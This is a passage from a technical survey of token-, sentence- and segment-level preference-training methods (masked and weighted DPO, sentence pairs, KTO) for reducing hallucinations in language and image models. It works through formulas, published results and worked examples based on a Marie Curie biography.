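The paper describes the effects as marginal, which fits the fall on HumanEval of 4 problems out of 164. The fall on MATH is more serious, because five points on a 5,000-problem test is about 250 problems. The rise on GPQA is just as large in points, but that test is much smaller and the untrained model scored little better than guessing. Without a DPO run on the same tests, nobody can tell whether the mask made the loss in mathematics larger or smaller.

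Gu and colleagues checked fluency by using an older language model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable the answers were. Average perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 44.20 to 34.91. They conclude that training did not harm the text's quality and may have improved it. However, generic or repetitive writing is also predictable, so the drop could also mean that the answers became blander.

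### Replications and other masks

Apart from the shared evaluator, the Mask-DPO results are limited by the use of only two test sets and two models of similar size, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues covers five other methods but not Mask-DPO. One of the five is FLAME, the response-level method of Lin and colleagues. When Gu and colleagues ran FLAME on their own data and test questions, it scored 62.96%, well above the untrained model's 49.19%. Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with FLAME and found no significant improvement in precision on biographies or general factual instructions. They used different data, smaller training budgets and small adapters instead of updating the whole model. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a large gain on one test set may not appear on another.

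A trainer could also apply the masked loss to the spans that newer annotators mark, rather than to whole sentences. *TTPO* (2026) uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning for mathematics, penalizing only the tokens of a failed solution that contain the mistake. In one geometry problem, it penalizes the claim that a horizontal line is vertical but not the correct arithmetic around it. Penalizing correct steps could harm skills that the model needs elsewhere, which is also the reason for not penalizing the true sentences of a rejected answer.

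Other masks don't use truth labels. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts how often each token occurs in a sample of the training answers and drops the most common ones from the DPO loss. *SparsePO* (2024) learns its masks during training. Both take less work than labeling sentences, but their only information about whether a statement is true comes from the preference pairs. A frequency mask would probably keep both "Oxford" and "Sorbonne", because both are rare, and training would push each one up or down depending on how its answer was ranked.

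Dropping text from the loss can also make a model worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trains models not to flatter or simply agree with users in conversations about autism therapy, gives separate weights to the tokens that two answers share and the tokens that differ. Setting the weight of the shared tokens to zero in both answers lowered the main score from 92.31 to 87.91 and made the output longer and more repetitive. The paper concludes that shared tokens anchor the model's behaviour even though they do not distinguish the better answer from the worse one. Mask-DPO removes text for a different reason, and its answers became shorter, but the TD-DPO result is still an argument for reducing the weight of some tokens instead of removing them completely.

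## Giving corrected segments more weight

A trainer can also keep every token in the loss but weight some more heavily than others. (A mask is the extreme case, where every weight is zero or one.) This gives more influence to the words that make an answer right or wrong, while the surrounding text keeps some. Finding those words is the hard part. In the earliest method of this kind, people found them by correcting the model's answers. Later methods estimate the weights automatically, and a bad estimate can give the important words less influence than they have in ordinary DPO.

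### Pairs made from corrections

In RLHF-V (December 2023), Yu and colleagues made preference pairs from their annotators' corrections to image descriptions, with the corrected text as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Suppose an annotator treated the biography of Marie Curie in the same way. The rejected answer would still give her a professorship at Oxford, the chosen answer would say the Sorbonne, and everything else would be identical. Ordinary DPO already assigns credit fairly well on such a pair. The words before the correction are the same in both answers, so their contributions cancel. The words after it follow slightly different text, so their contributions cancel only approximately. Most of the remaining training signal makes "Oxford" less likely and "Sorbonne" more likely, whereas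 Mask-DPO would leave the Oxford error alone.

### The weighted score

Yu and colleagues add weights to these pairs in a loss they call dense DPO. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|.$$

$U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of changed tokens, and $\gamma$ is the extra weight on tokens in $C$. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. Yu and colleagues use $\gamma=5$ and $\beta=0.5$.

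If a correction changes 4 of an answer's 40 tokens and all tokens are weighted equally, the changed tokens make up 4/40, or 10%, of the total weight in the score. Giving each changed token a weight of 5 raises that share to 20/56, or about 36%, because the 4 changed tokens count as 20 and the other 36 still count as 36.

Dividing by $N$ stops longer answers from having more total weight. In ordinary DPO, every token has a weight of one, so an answer's total weight is its length in tokens. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's length bias to the difference in total weight between the chosen and rejected answers. In dense DPO, both answers always have a total weight of one.

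The division also makes every push smaller. At the start of training, the factor on a changed token in the example is 0.25 × 5/56, or about 0.022, whereas ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$ would put a factor of 0.25 on every token. The changed tokens therefore get five times the push of the unchanged tokens, but only about one eleventh of the push they would get from DPO.

A correction that changes the length of the text can also affect the tokens it leaves unchanged. Suppose an annotator deletes the four wrong tokens without replacing them. $N$ is then 36 for the chosen answer and 56 for the rejected one, so the weights on the shared tokens no longer cancel. Each shared token gets a net weight of 1/36 − 1/56, or about +0.010, so training makes the remaining text more likely, including any errors the annotator missed.

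### How much the weights contributed

Yu and colleagues trained Muffin, an image model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. On Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with a list of those in the image, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. In a broader test of 146 answers checked by people, the share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%. The paper's headline figure of a 34.8% reduction corresponds to hallucinated objects in the same test.

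The weights account for little of this improvement. RLHF-V also fine-tunes on an existing set of questions and answers about images, and the ablations show the effect of each part. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Answers with a hallucination, out of 146 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 109 |
| Question-and-answer data only | 95 |
| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 |
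| The same, plus corrections with dense DPO | 81 |

Dense DPO beat ordinary DPO by three answers. It made position errors in fewer answers (11 against 17) but number errors in more (21 against 17), and the two methods tied on object errors. It also won by two answers on a second benchmark, but that benchmark's 96 questions are among the first benchmark's 146. Ordinary DPO has neither the extra weight nor the division by $N$, so either one could explain even this small difference.

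The evidence for the correction pairs themselves is better. Training on them with ordinary DPO removed 11 hallucinated answers, and the pairs are probably the main reason 200 corrections worked about as well as 2,200 whole-answer rankings. Other researchers had collected those rankings for LLaVA-RLHF, which hallucinated in 72.6% of the 146 answers. Its developers had used 10,000 rankings in all, but they started from a different model.

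Corrections may work less well for answers from memory. An image model has the picture as evidence for a correction, but a text model may have no evidence that Curie taught at the Sorbonne. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed image descriptions written by GPT-4V, a stronger model. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's starting rate. Lin and colleagues saw something similar with biographies and suspected that unfamiliar facts were the cause. Human corrections change much less of the text, but the extra weight falls on the changed words, which may state unfamiliar facts. For answers from memory, deleting a wrong detail may therefore be safer than replacing it.

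Newer methods have largely stopped collecting human corrections. RLAIF-V uses feedback from AI models. According to Guo and colleagues, SENTINEL checks sentences with object detectors and builds its preference pairs without human annotators. OPA-DPO still uses expert revisions, but first fine-tunes the model on them so that the corrected text is closer to what the model would write. CHiP (2025) combines preference losses for whole answers, segments and tokens.

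The original corrections remain useful as training data, and Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train on an expanded set of 5,700 pairs in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. They also list earlier results on AMBER, a benchmark of about 1,000 images. RLHF-V's 13-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 25.1% of descriptions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLAIF-V hallucinated in 16.2%, but its training used over ten times as many pairs.

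### Weights from the model's confidence

Weights can be estimated without annotators, but the estimator can give high weights to the wrong tokens. In the 40-token example, if it mistakenly gives the weight of 5 to four unchanged tokens, the changed tokens carry only 4/56 of the score, or 7%, compared with 10% without weighting.

*ASPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) weights each sentence of the chosen answer by its similarity to the image and by the model's own confidence in it. Similarity is measured by CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, and confidence by how predictable the sentence is to the model itself. *ASPO* rescales each signal so that the lowest-scoring sentence in the answer gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then averages the two to get $w_i$. Each sentence's log-ratio $r_i$ is multiplied by $1+w_i$, so no sentence counts more than twice as much as another. Sentences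 in the rejected answer keep equal weights.

The method also rescales the chosen answer's total. As printed, the margin is

$$M^*=\beta\,\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i(1+w_i)r_i}\sum_i(1+w_i)r_i-\beta\,r(y_l).$$

The two weighted sums cancel, which leaves the ordinary DPO margin. The weights can therefore affect training only if the software treats the fraction as a constant when it computes gradients. Even then, the fraction can be negative. Suppose a chosen answer has two sentences with log-ratios of 0.5 and −0.4 and weights $w_i$ of 0 and 1. The plain sum is 0.1 and the weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the fraction is −1/3 and training makes both sentences less likely. Dense DPO avoids this because it divides by a sum of weights, which is always positive.

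ASPO's reported results are nevertheless better than DPO's. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image model, the average over nine benchmarks was 62.59 before training, 63.12 with DPO and 65.16 with ASPO. More than half of the gain over DPO came from one benchmark, a test of open-ended conversation. On a separate measure of hallucination, where lower is better, ASPO reduced the model's score from 36.7 to 33.9, while DPO raised it to 40.1. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

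Confidence alone gave the same average as both signals together, so the approach is easy to transfer to text, where there is no image to compare with. But confidence is only a proxy for truth. If the model is most sure of the Oxford sentence, confidence weighting doubles the weight of an error that DPO was already reinforcing. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 also turns even trivial differences within an answer into large differences in weight.

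The method is also sensitive to the unit of text for which its signals are calculated. When Wang and colleagues used single tokens, the average fell to 59.56, below that of the untrained model, and when they used whole answers, it fell to 54.90.

### Weights from uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on what is difficult for the model. Earlier methods emphasized tokens whose probability depends strongly on the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mostly reinforces what the model already recognizes, because during training its token probabilities are insensitive to the image details it misses.

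To find those details, they blur the image and record which token the model would then choose at each position. They return to the clear image and compare the model's raw scores for the two candidates:

$$u_t=\ell(\hat y_t)-\ell(y_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token in the answer, $\hat y_t$ is the token the model picks with the blurred image, and $\ell$ is the score with the clear image. Suppose a chosen description mentions "ships", but the model picks "buildings" with the blurred image. If "buildings" still scores higher than "ships" with the clear image, $u_t$ is positive, which suggests that the model is relying on language patterns rather than the picture.

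In the chosen answer, the method raises the weights of the 40% of tokens that depend least on the image as $u_t$ increases, up to 1.3. In the rejected answer, it lowers the weights of the 40% that depend most on the image, down to 0.7, to avoid penalizing correct observations. These adjustments are much smaller than the fivefold weight in RLHF-V.

The size of the gain depends on the data. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination, which was 34.7% before training.

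| Training data | DPO | Uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5,700 pairs with human feedback | 22.9% | 17.4% |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 pairs with AI feedback | 13.4% | 12.5% |

Switching to the larger dataset helped ordinary DPO more than the weights did on the smaller one. Nearly all of the weights' benefit came from the chosen answer. Reducing the penalties in the rejected answer helped only a little on the smaller dataset (21.7%, against 22.9% for DPO) and made the result slightly worse on the larger one (14.1%, against 13.4%).

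Part of the gain could come from larger gradients overall. The weights multiply the log-probability under the trained model but not under the reference model, so the margin starts below zero. For example, if ten chosen tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and a weight of 1.2, the weighting lowers the margin by 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$, which makes the initial gradient on every token in the pair about 23% larger. The method also made Qwen2.5-VL-3B less likely to answer "yes". Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about images fell from 90.0% to 85.1%, although ordinary DPO lowered it almost as much, to 86.2%.

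Wang and colleagues give more weight to text the model is confident about, while Zhang and colleagues give more weight to text it is unsure of, yet both report improvements over DPO. Both approaches may work because the chosen answers differ in reliability. People have corrected the chosen answers in RLHF-V's data, so an unexpected word there is probably something the model should learn. Wang and colleagues train on the model's own unchecked answers, where an unexpected word is more likely to be a mistake.

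Factuality training from memory usually resembles the second case. If a chosen biography contains errors, the most uncertain tokens probably include many of them, and an uncertainty weight would reinforce those errors. Correct text can also cause problems. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the chosen description mentions people too far in the background for the model to detect. Extra weight on those words could teach the model to mention people it cannot detect.

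### Token importance

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested estimated weights on text in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, TI-DPO, measures how strongly each token affects the model's top prediction at the end of the answer. It combines this measure with a bell-shaped curve that gives more weight to the middle of the text, and adds a second loss that moves new samples towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

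On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, DPO scored 56.7 and TI-DPO scored 62.0, averaged over three models. TIS-DPO, which takes its weights from the difference in probability between two contrasting models, scored 62.5. These are the most relevant results for factuality, but resisting a familiar misconception is a different task from getting twenty details of a biography right.

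Ablations on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model suggest that where the weights are placed matters. The full method scored 86.8 on reliability, compared with 80.0 for equal weights and 78.0 for random weights. But a good part of the gain comes from the bell-shaped curve, which ignores what the words mean. Removing it lowered the score to 82.5. The importance measure is not directly connected to truth either. For example, changing "Oxford" to "Sorbonne" may have almost no effect on how a biography ends.

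An independent comparison found no advantage for TI-DPO on other tasks. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several methods on the same 209,000 pairs. On 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, TI-DPO averaged 40.91, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO. None of the benchmarks measures the accuracy of long factual answers.

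Their own method, GAW-PO, scored 41.99. It compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen answers and reduces the penalty where the two point in similar directions. This could protect a true statement in a rejected biography, but only if penalizing it would work against the chosen text. It could also protect an error that appears in both answers. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. The method in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only two extra passes through the model per example, because it takes the weights from the model's attention as the model compares the answers. Its main results are all on general chat benchmarks.

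Any test of estimated weights should include a run with the same weights in random order. This separates the benefit of weighting the right words from the effect of making the overall training signal weaker or stronger. Dutulescu and colleagues ran a similar control, and random weights with the same average did worse than their own weights.

A trainer who has sentence labels from an evaluator can use them to set the weights directly. In the original pair of Curie biographies, a weight of 0.2 on the two sentences that Mask-DPO leaves out would reduce the wrong pushes on them from 0.0435 to about 0.009. Both sentences would stay in the loss, which may help keep the model's behaviour stable, but training would still push them slightly in the wrong direction.

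## Pairing alternative sentences after the same opening

Trainers can apply masks and weights to pairs of whole answers after the model has written them, or they can build pairs that need neither. Both texts in such a pair start with the same sentences, then one continues with a true sentence and the other with a false one. Ordinary DPO then trains only on the two continuations.

### Why the opening cancels

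Let $c$ be the shared opening, $s_w$ the true continuation and $s_l$ the false one. Write $r(c)$ for the opening's log-ratio and $r(s\mid c)$ for the log-ratio of a sentence that follows it. The margin is

$$m=\beta\left[r(c)+r(s_w\mid c)-r(c)-r(s_l\mid c)\right]=\beta\left[r(s_w\mid c)-r(s_l\mid c)\right].$$

The two copies of $r(c)$ are identical because a language model computes each token's probability only from the text before it. Their gradients are identical too, so the loss does not push the opening in either direction. (Its probability can still drift, as with masked sentences.)

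Only the words before the first difference cancel exactly. Suppose a trainer takes the biography "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She held a professorship at the Sorbonne. She lived in Paris for most of her life" and makes a rejected version by changing "the Sorbonne" to "Oxford". The log-ratios below are invented.

| Sentence | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
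| Born in Warsaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Professorship at the Sorbonne / Oxford | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Lived in Paris | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.12, and 0.02 of that comes from the last sentence. Its words are the same in both versions, but the model predicts them after different text. Training makes "She lived in Paris" more likely after "the Sorbonne" and less likely after "Oxford", although it is true in both versions. RLHF-V's corrected answers have the same flaw. Cutting both versions off after the second sentence leaves a margin of 0.10, all from the professorship. The words "She held a professorship at" also cancel, so the gradient comes from the name of the university.

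*GPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, assumes that the reference model writes both continuations in such a pair and that the trainer prefers the one with the higher advantage, which is how much a step raises the expected final reward. Under these assumptions, DPO has the same optimal model as training that weights each step's log-probability by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage. With $\beta=0.1$, a step whose advantage is 0.1 higher gets 2.7 times the weight. The label should therefore measure advantage, and a truth label is a good substitute only if the sentence has little effect on the accuracy of later ones.

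### The forerunner in mathematics

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) used this construction for mathematical reasoning in *Step-DPO*. They noticed that most wrong solutions start correctly, so rejecting the whole solution also penalizes good steps. To build a pair, they collected solutions with a wrong final answer and had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step. They then sampled new continuations from the last correct step, kept those that reached the right answer, and used the first new step as the chosen step.

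One of their problems is to find a remainder after division by 12. The first three steps correctly arrive at −2505. The rejected fourth step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, while the chosen step divides and finds the remainder, 3. Training on about 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on MATH from 61.7% to 64.7% for the group's own fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and from 54.8% to 55.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

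In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object that the method ignores all steps except the erroneous one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. Biographies are harder still because they have no final answer, which in mathematics gives some evidence about the steps that led to it. An evaluator therefore has to check each candidate sentence.

### Sampling the next sentence

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, apply the idea to image descriptions. Their method, SENTINEL, builds its pairs as follows:

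1. The model samples several candidates for the next sentence of a description, stopping each at the full stop.
2. A parser lists the physical objects in each candidate. From "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table", it takes the cat, the chair and the table.
3. Two object detectors look for each object in the image. If both find it, it counts as factual, and if neither does, as hallucinated. Objects on which they disagree are uncertain, and the method ignores them.
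4. A sentence with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected continuation, and one with only factual objects becomes the chosen one.
5. The chosen sentence joins the opening, and the process repeats until the description ends.

Peng and colleagues built 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B from about 4,000 images, without human labels or a large commercial model, and trained for one pass over the data. The paper gives the learning rate as 2 × 10⁻⁷ in one place and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in another, so anyone repeating the work will have to test it.

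The table compares the result with other ways of training the same model. The first two columns show the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object. MM-Vet is a general test of conversation about images.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 31.0 |
| HA-DPO: whole answers rewritten by GPT-4 | 37.0% | 30.9% | 30.6 |
| RLAIF-V: whole answers, AI feedback | 7.8% | 15.7% | 29.9 |
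| TPO: best and worst version of each topic | 5.6% | 20.5% | 25.7 |
| SENTINEL | 4.3% | 14.6% | 32.6 |

SENTINEL beat RLAIF-V on AMBER by only about 11 descriptions in 1,000, but unlike RLAIF-V, it did not lower the MM-Vet score. The method also worked on newer models, reducing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 15.0% to 4.7%. The detectors check only whether objects are present, but LLaVA-1.5-7B also improved on AMBER's separate questions about other details. Its F1 score rose by 6.3 points for the existence of objects, 4.9 for their number, and 1.0 to 3.6 for attributes, states, relations and actions. On HallusionBench, which tests reasoning about images and visual illusions, LLaVA's accuracy rose only from 46.9% to 47.6%.

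The trained model may also be describing less. Before training, Peng and colleagues tried a filter that sampled five candidates for each sentence and kept one that a detector had passed. This reduced the Object HalBench rate only to 33.5%. Training did far better, partly because it used two detectors, but probably also because the model learned to avoid doubtful objects. In one example, the untrained model lists a bathtub, a sink, a shower, a mirror, bottles, a toothbrush and a cup. The trained model describes a mirror, two sinks and the colour scheme, and omits the shower that GPT-4V reports in the same picture. GPT-4o-mini still rated the trained model's descriptions as slightly more detailed on average (8.32 against 8.21 out of 10). The paper's three AMBER measures for descriptions all concern hallucination, so they do not show how many real objects the model stopped mentioning.

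### Error-free openings

In SENTINEL, every opening consists of sentences that passed the detectors. Peng and colleagues also tested openings that the model wrote by choosing its most probable words, with any errors left in, and openings built from hallucinated sentences.

| Opening | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| The model's own | 8.6% | 15.6% |
| Hallucinated | 14.3% | 18.6% |

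Error-free openings did best on both tests, though on AMBER they led the model's own openings by only one point. The model's own openings show the situations it gets into, but once training has removed most errors, clean openings are closer to what it will write. However, pairs with clean openings contain no examples of how to continue after a mistake. This matters more for a model that still makes many mistakes, because its later errors may depend on earlier ones.

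The quality of the opening may also explain most of SENTINEL's advantage over response-level training. Peng and colleagues trained the same model with standard DPO on 8,600 pairs of complete descriptions, and it hallucinated in 10.1% of descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 4.3% for SENTINEL. They built the chosen descriptions from clean sentences and the rejected ones from hallucinated sentences. DPO rarely pushes a sentence in the wrong direction on such pairs, so avoiding those errors cannot explain much of SENTINEL's lead. But most rejected sentences in the complete pairs follow earlier hallucinations, and the table above suggests that training on sentences in that position works poorly. Peng and colleagues instead argue that large differences between complete descriptions make the gradients unstable. They also criticize Mask-DPO for neglecting the effect of the text it masks,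 but they did not run it on their data.

Most of the benefit comes from the first error in each description. When Peng and colleagues built pairs only at that point, keeping the number of pairs the same, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 5.3%. Including pairs from later points lowered the rate by another percentage point.

### Where the true sentence comes from

Lai and colleagues use a correct step generated by the model itself, because one written by a person or GPT-4 can be so improbable under the model that it is hard to make more likely through training. They report better results with the model's own steps. Peng and colleagues tested style separately from content by having GPT-4 rephrase both sentences of each pair without changing the facts. This made little difference to hallucination (4.8% against 4.3%), but the MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 31.3.

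Neither experiment shows what happens when the true sentence contains a fact the model does not know, which is the main risk in taking that sentence from a reference text. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence from image descriptions in *Beyond Saying Less*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods and scored it on accuracy and coverage of the objects in the image. On AMBER, the model scored 76.5 before this training, 77.7 after ordinary DPO and 67.8 after OPA-DPO, which trains on expert revisions. This is only a reason for caution, because they were testing rivals to their own method and the DPO and OPA-DPO runs differ in more than the source of the text.

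Using the model's own samples also helps with facts it must recall from memory, because they show whether it can produce the true sentence. If it never does, the trainer can skip that fact.

### How many samples a pair needs

A usable pair needs at least one true and one false candidate. If each of $n$ samples has an independent chance $p$ of being true, the chance of getting both is

$$1-(1-p)^n-p^n.$$

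With $p=0.2$ and eight samples, this is $1-0.8^8-0.2^8$, or about 83%.

| Chance that a sentence is true | 5 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 23% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 20% or 80% | 67% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so facts the model nearly always gets right produce as few pairs as facts it nearly always gets wrong. Sampling therefore concentrates the training data on facts the model gets right about half the time, where a preference is most likely to help.

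Requiring an error-free opening makes late sentences harder to reach. If each candidate sentence has a 20% chance of being true, all eight candidates at a given position are false 17% of the time, and the opening cannot be extended. Only about 19% of attempts would reach the tenth sentence, compared with about 97% if the chance were 50%. The trainer can sample more candidates at difficult points or accept that most pairs will come from the start of the answer.

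These figures assume perfect labels. If the evaluator is right 85% of the time and all eight candidates are false, there is a 73% chance that it labels at least one of them true, and training will then reward one false sentence over another. Even when 20% of candidates are true, only 59% of those labelled true are correct. That share rises to 89% if the trainer accepts a candidate as true only when two such evaluators, with independent errors, both label it true.

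SENTINEL uses two detectors in this way. In its experiments, poor labels raised hallucination rates about as much as bad openings did. Training with only one detector gave rates of 12.3% or 14.3% on Object HalBench, depending on the detector, while using both gave 6.6%. In a separate comparison, treating uncertain objects as factual instead of ignoring them raised the rate from 4.3% to 10.3%, and treating them as hallucinated raised it to 8.3%.

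### Pairs from single claims in text

Work on text has used related methods. *LongDPO* (2025) uses a tree search to build step-by-step pairs for long-form writing. It keeps a memory of earlier content for factual consistency and uses written critiques to improve weak chosen candidates, but it aims to improve long-form writing in general. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has a language model edit only the undesirable words of a rejected answer to produce the chosen one. A trainer could edit a single false claim in the same way and cut both texts off after the edit, so that there is no later text whose terms in the loss need to cancel.

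In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) separate claims from the answers that contain them. They start with about 2,700 ordinary pairs of biographies and use ChatGPT to extract the claims. They then ask the model being trained several times whether each claim is true. If it answers inconsistently, they pair a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers respond to the same question about the same claim, so the credit falls entirely on the verdict. But this teaches the model to judge claims it is shown, which may not carry over to writing.

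Adding 2,063 of these pairs to the biographies gave mixed results. The table shows the DPO runs, with factual precision for long-form answers and accuracy for short answers.

| Model and training pairs | Biographies | Other long answers | False-premise questions | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Whole answers only | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
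| With single claims | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Whole answers only | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| With single claims | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

Yuan and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.45%, but much of it comes from questions with short answers. They repeated the experiment with five preference losses, which gives ten scores per model on the two long-form tests. The extra pairs raised all ten scores for Llama-2 and lowered nine of ten for Llama-3. These tests have only 44 biographies and 100 other long answers, so any single difference means little, but the overall pattern gives no reason to expect single-claim pairs to improve the long answers of a stronger model. For Llama-3 trained with DPO, the average over all four tests was still lower than before training (76.2 against 78.2).

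### Omission and organization

If one biography says "the Sorbonne" and the other says "Oxford", the pair can teach the model which university to name but not to leave the university out, because both versions name one. With freely sampled sentences, the true candidate might instead be "She died in 1934", and preferring that to the Oxford sentence teaches the model to skip the professorship. A trainer can also offer the end of the answer as a candidate, so that the model can learn to stop when every available sentence is false.

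Too many such pairs would teach the model to say little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes this problem with whole answers. The chosen answer tends to be shorter because it contains fewer false statements, and DPO training produced much shorter answers even though the two answers in a pair differed in length by at most about 10%. A similar bias could arise with single sentences if the true candidate is usually the vaguer one.

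*EAVer* (2026), a method for training fact-checkers, suggests a remedy. It uses 794 pairs that differ only in the verdicts on claims. The correction changes "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 pairs and does the reverse in 389, so a model cannot satisfy them all by rejecting every claim. Someone training a writing model could likewise balance pairs in which the better sentence omits a detail against pairs in which it supplies a correct one.

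Pairs that differ by a single name also risk likelihood displacement, the drop in the chosen text's probability that Razin and colleagues traced to very similar answers. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute such drops to the rejected answer's dominant influence on the loss, and limit that influence. According to *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), some researchers favour pairs with the largest possible gap in quality, while others favour minimal differences.

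Sentence pairs also contain little information about the answer as a whole, such as whether it covers the important events or puts them in a sensible order. SENTINEL may encourage repetition, because its preferred sentences are true ones that mention an object already in the description. Combining sentence pairs with whole-answer pairs could help. When Peng and colleagues added 6,000 of their sentence pairs to HA-DPO's data, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 37.0% to 8.0%, and the MM-Vet score rose from 30.6 to 33.5. Compared with training on sentence pairs alone, the MM-Vet score was slightly higher, but the hallucination rate was nearly twice as high.

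## Training on single labelled sentences without pairs

Building sentence pairs requires sampling true and false continuations of the same opening. KTO avoids this step because it needs only a good or bad label for each text. A trainer can treat the prompt and all earlier sentences as the input and the next sentence as the reply. Every sentence the evaluator has labelled then becomes a training example, even if no other answer contains a matching sentence.

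### Labelled segments in image descriptions

This kind of training predates KTO. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 photographs generated by the image model InstructBLIP. Ten annotators divided the descriptions into segments, often shorter than a sentence, and marked each one as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. "Analysis" covers subjective interpretation, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life.

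For a segment with log-ratio $r$, given the image, the prompt and the text before it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta r)&\text{if the segment is accurate,}\\-\log\sigma(-\beta r)&\text{if it is inaccurate.}\end{cases}$$

In one version, Gunjal and colleagues left analysis segments out of the loss, and in another they penalized them like inaccurate segments. They then had people check descriptions of 50 new photographs and calculated the share of words that were accurate, excluding analysis.

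| Training | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | – |
| Analysis left out | 83% | 75% |
| Analysis penalized | 70% | 58% |

Penalizing sentences of analysis eliminated the gain. InstructBLIP often ends a description with one, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that making this ending less likely led the model to keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to say. Something similar could happen with biographies if an evaluator rejects closing remarks such as "she remains an inspiration to scientists" because it finds no evidence for them.

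With analysis left out, training did about as well as sampling 16 descriptions and keeping the one that a separate reward model scored highest (82%). Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the trained model's descriptions were slightly more generic than before. They did not train a model on preferences between whole descriptions, so the experiment cannot show how much the finer labels contributed.

### What KTO changes

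KTO differs from the segment loss in two ways. It compares a text's log-ratio with the average drift $z_0$ instead of with zero, and it uses the logistic function itself instead of its logarithm. The size of the push on a text is then

$$\lambda\beta\,\sigma(u)\left[1-\sigma(u)\right],\qquad u=\beta(r-z_0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the text's class. The push is strongest, at $\lambda\beta/4$, when the text has drifted by the average amount, and it fades in both directions. In the segment loss, by contrast, the push on an inaccurate segment keeps growing towards $\beta$ as the segment becomes more likely. KTO largely ignores such an example. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage with noisy labels, because an example that stays far on the wrong side of the average may be mislabelled. The disadvantage is that KTO may also ignore facts that are merely hard to learn.

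Their experiments on whole answers support both changes. Restoring the logarithm lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, by 9.4. Removing $z_0$ lowered the two scores by 4.0 and 3.6 points. Neither test measures factual accuracy.

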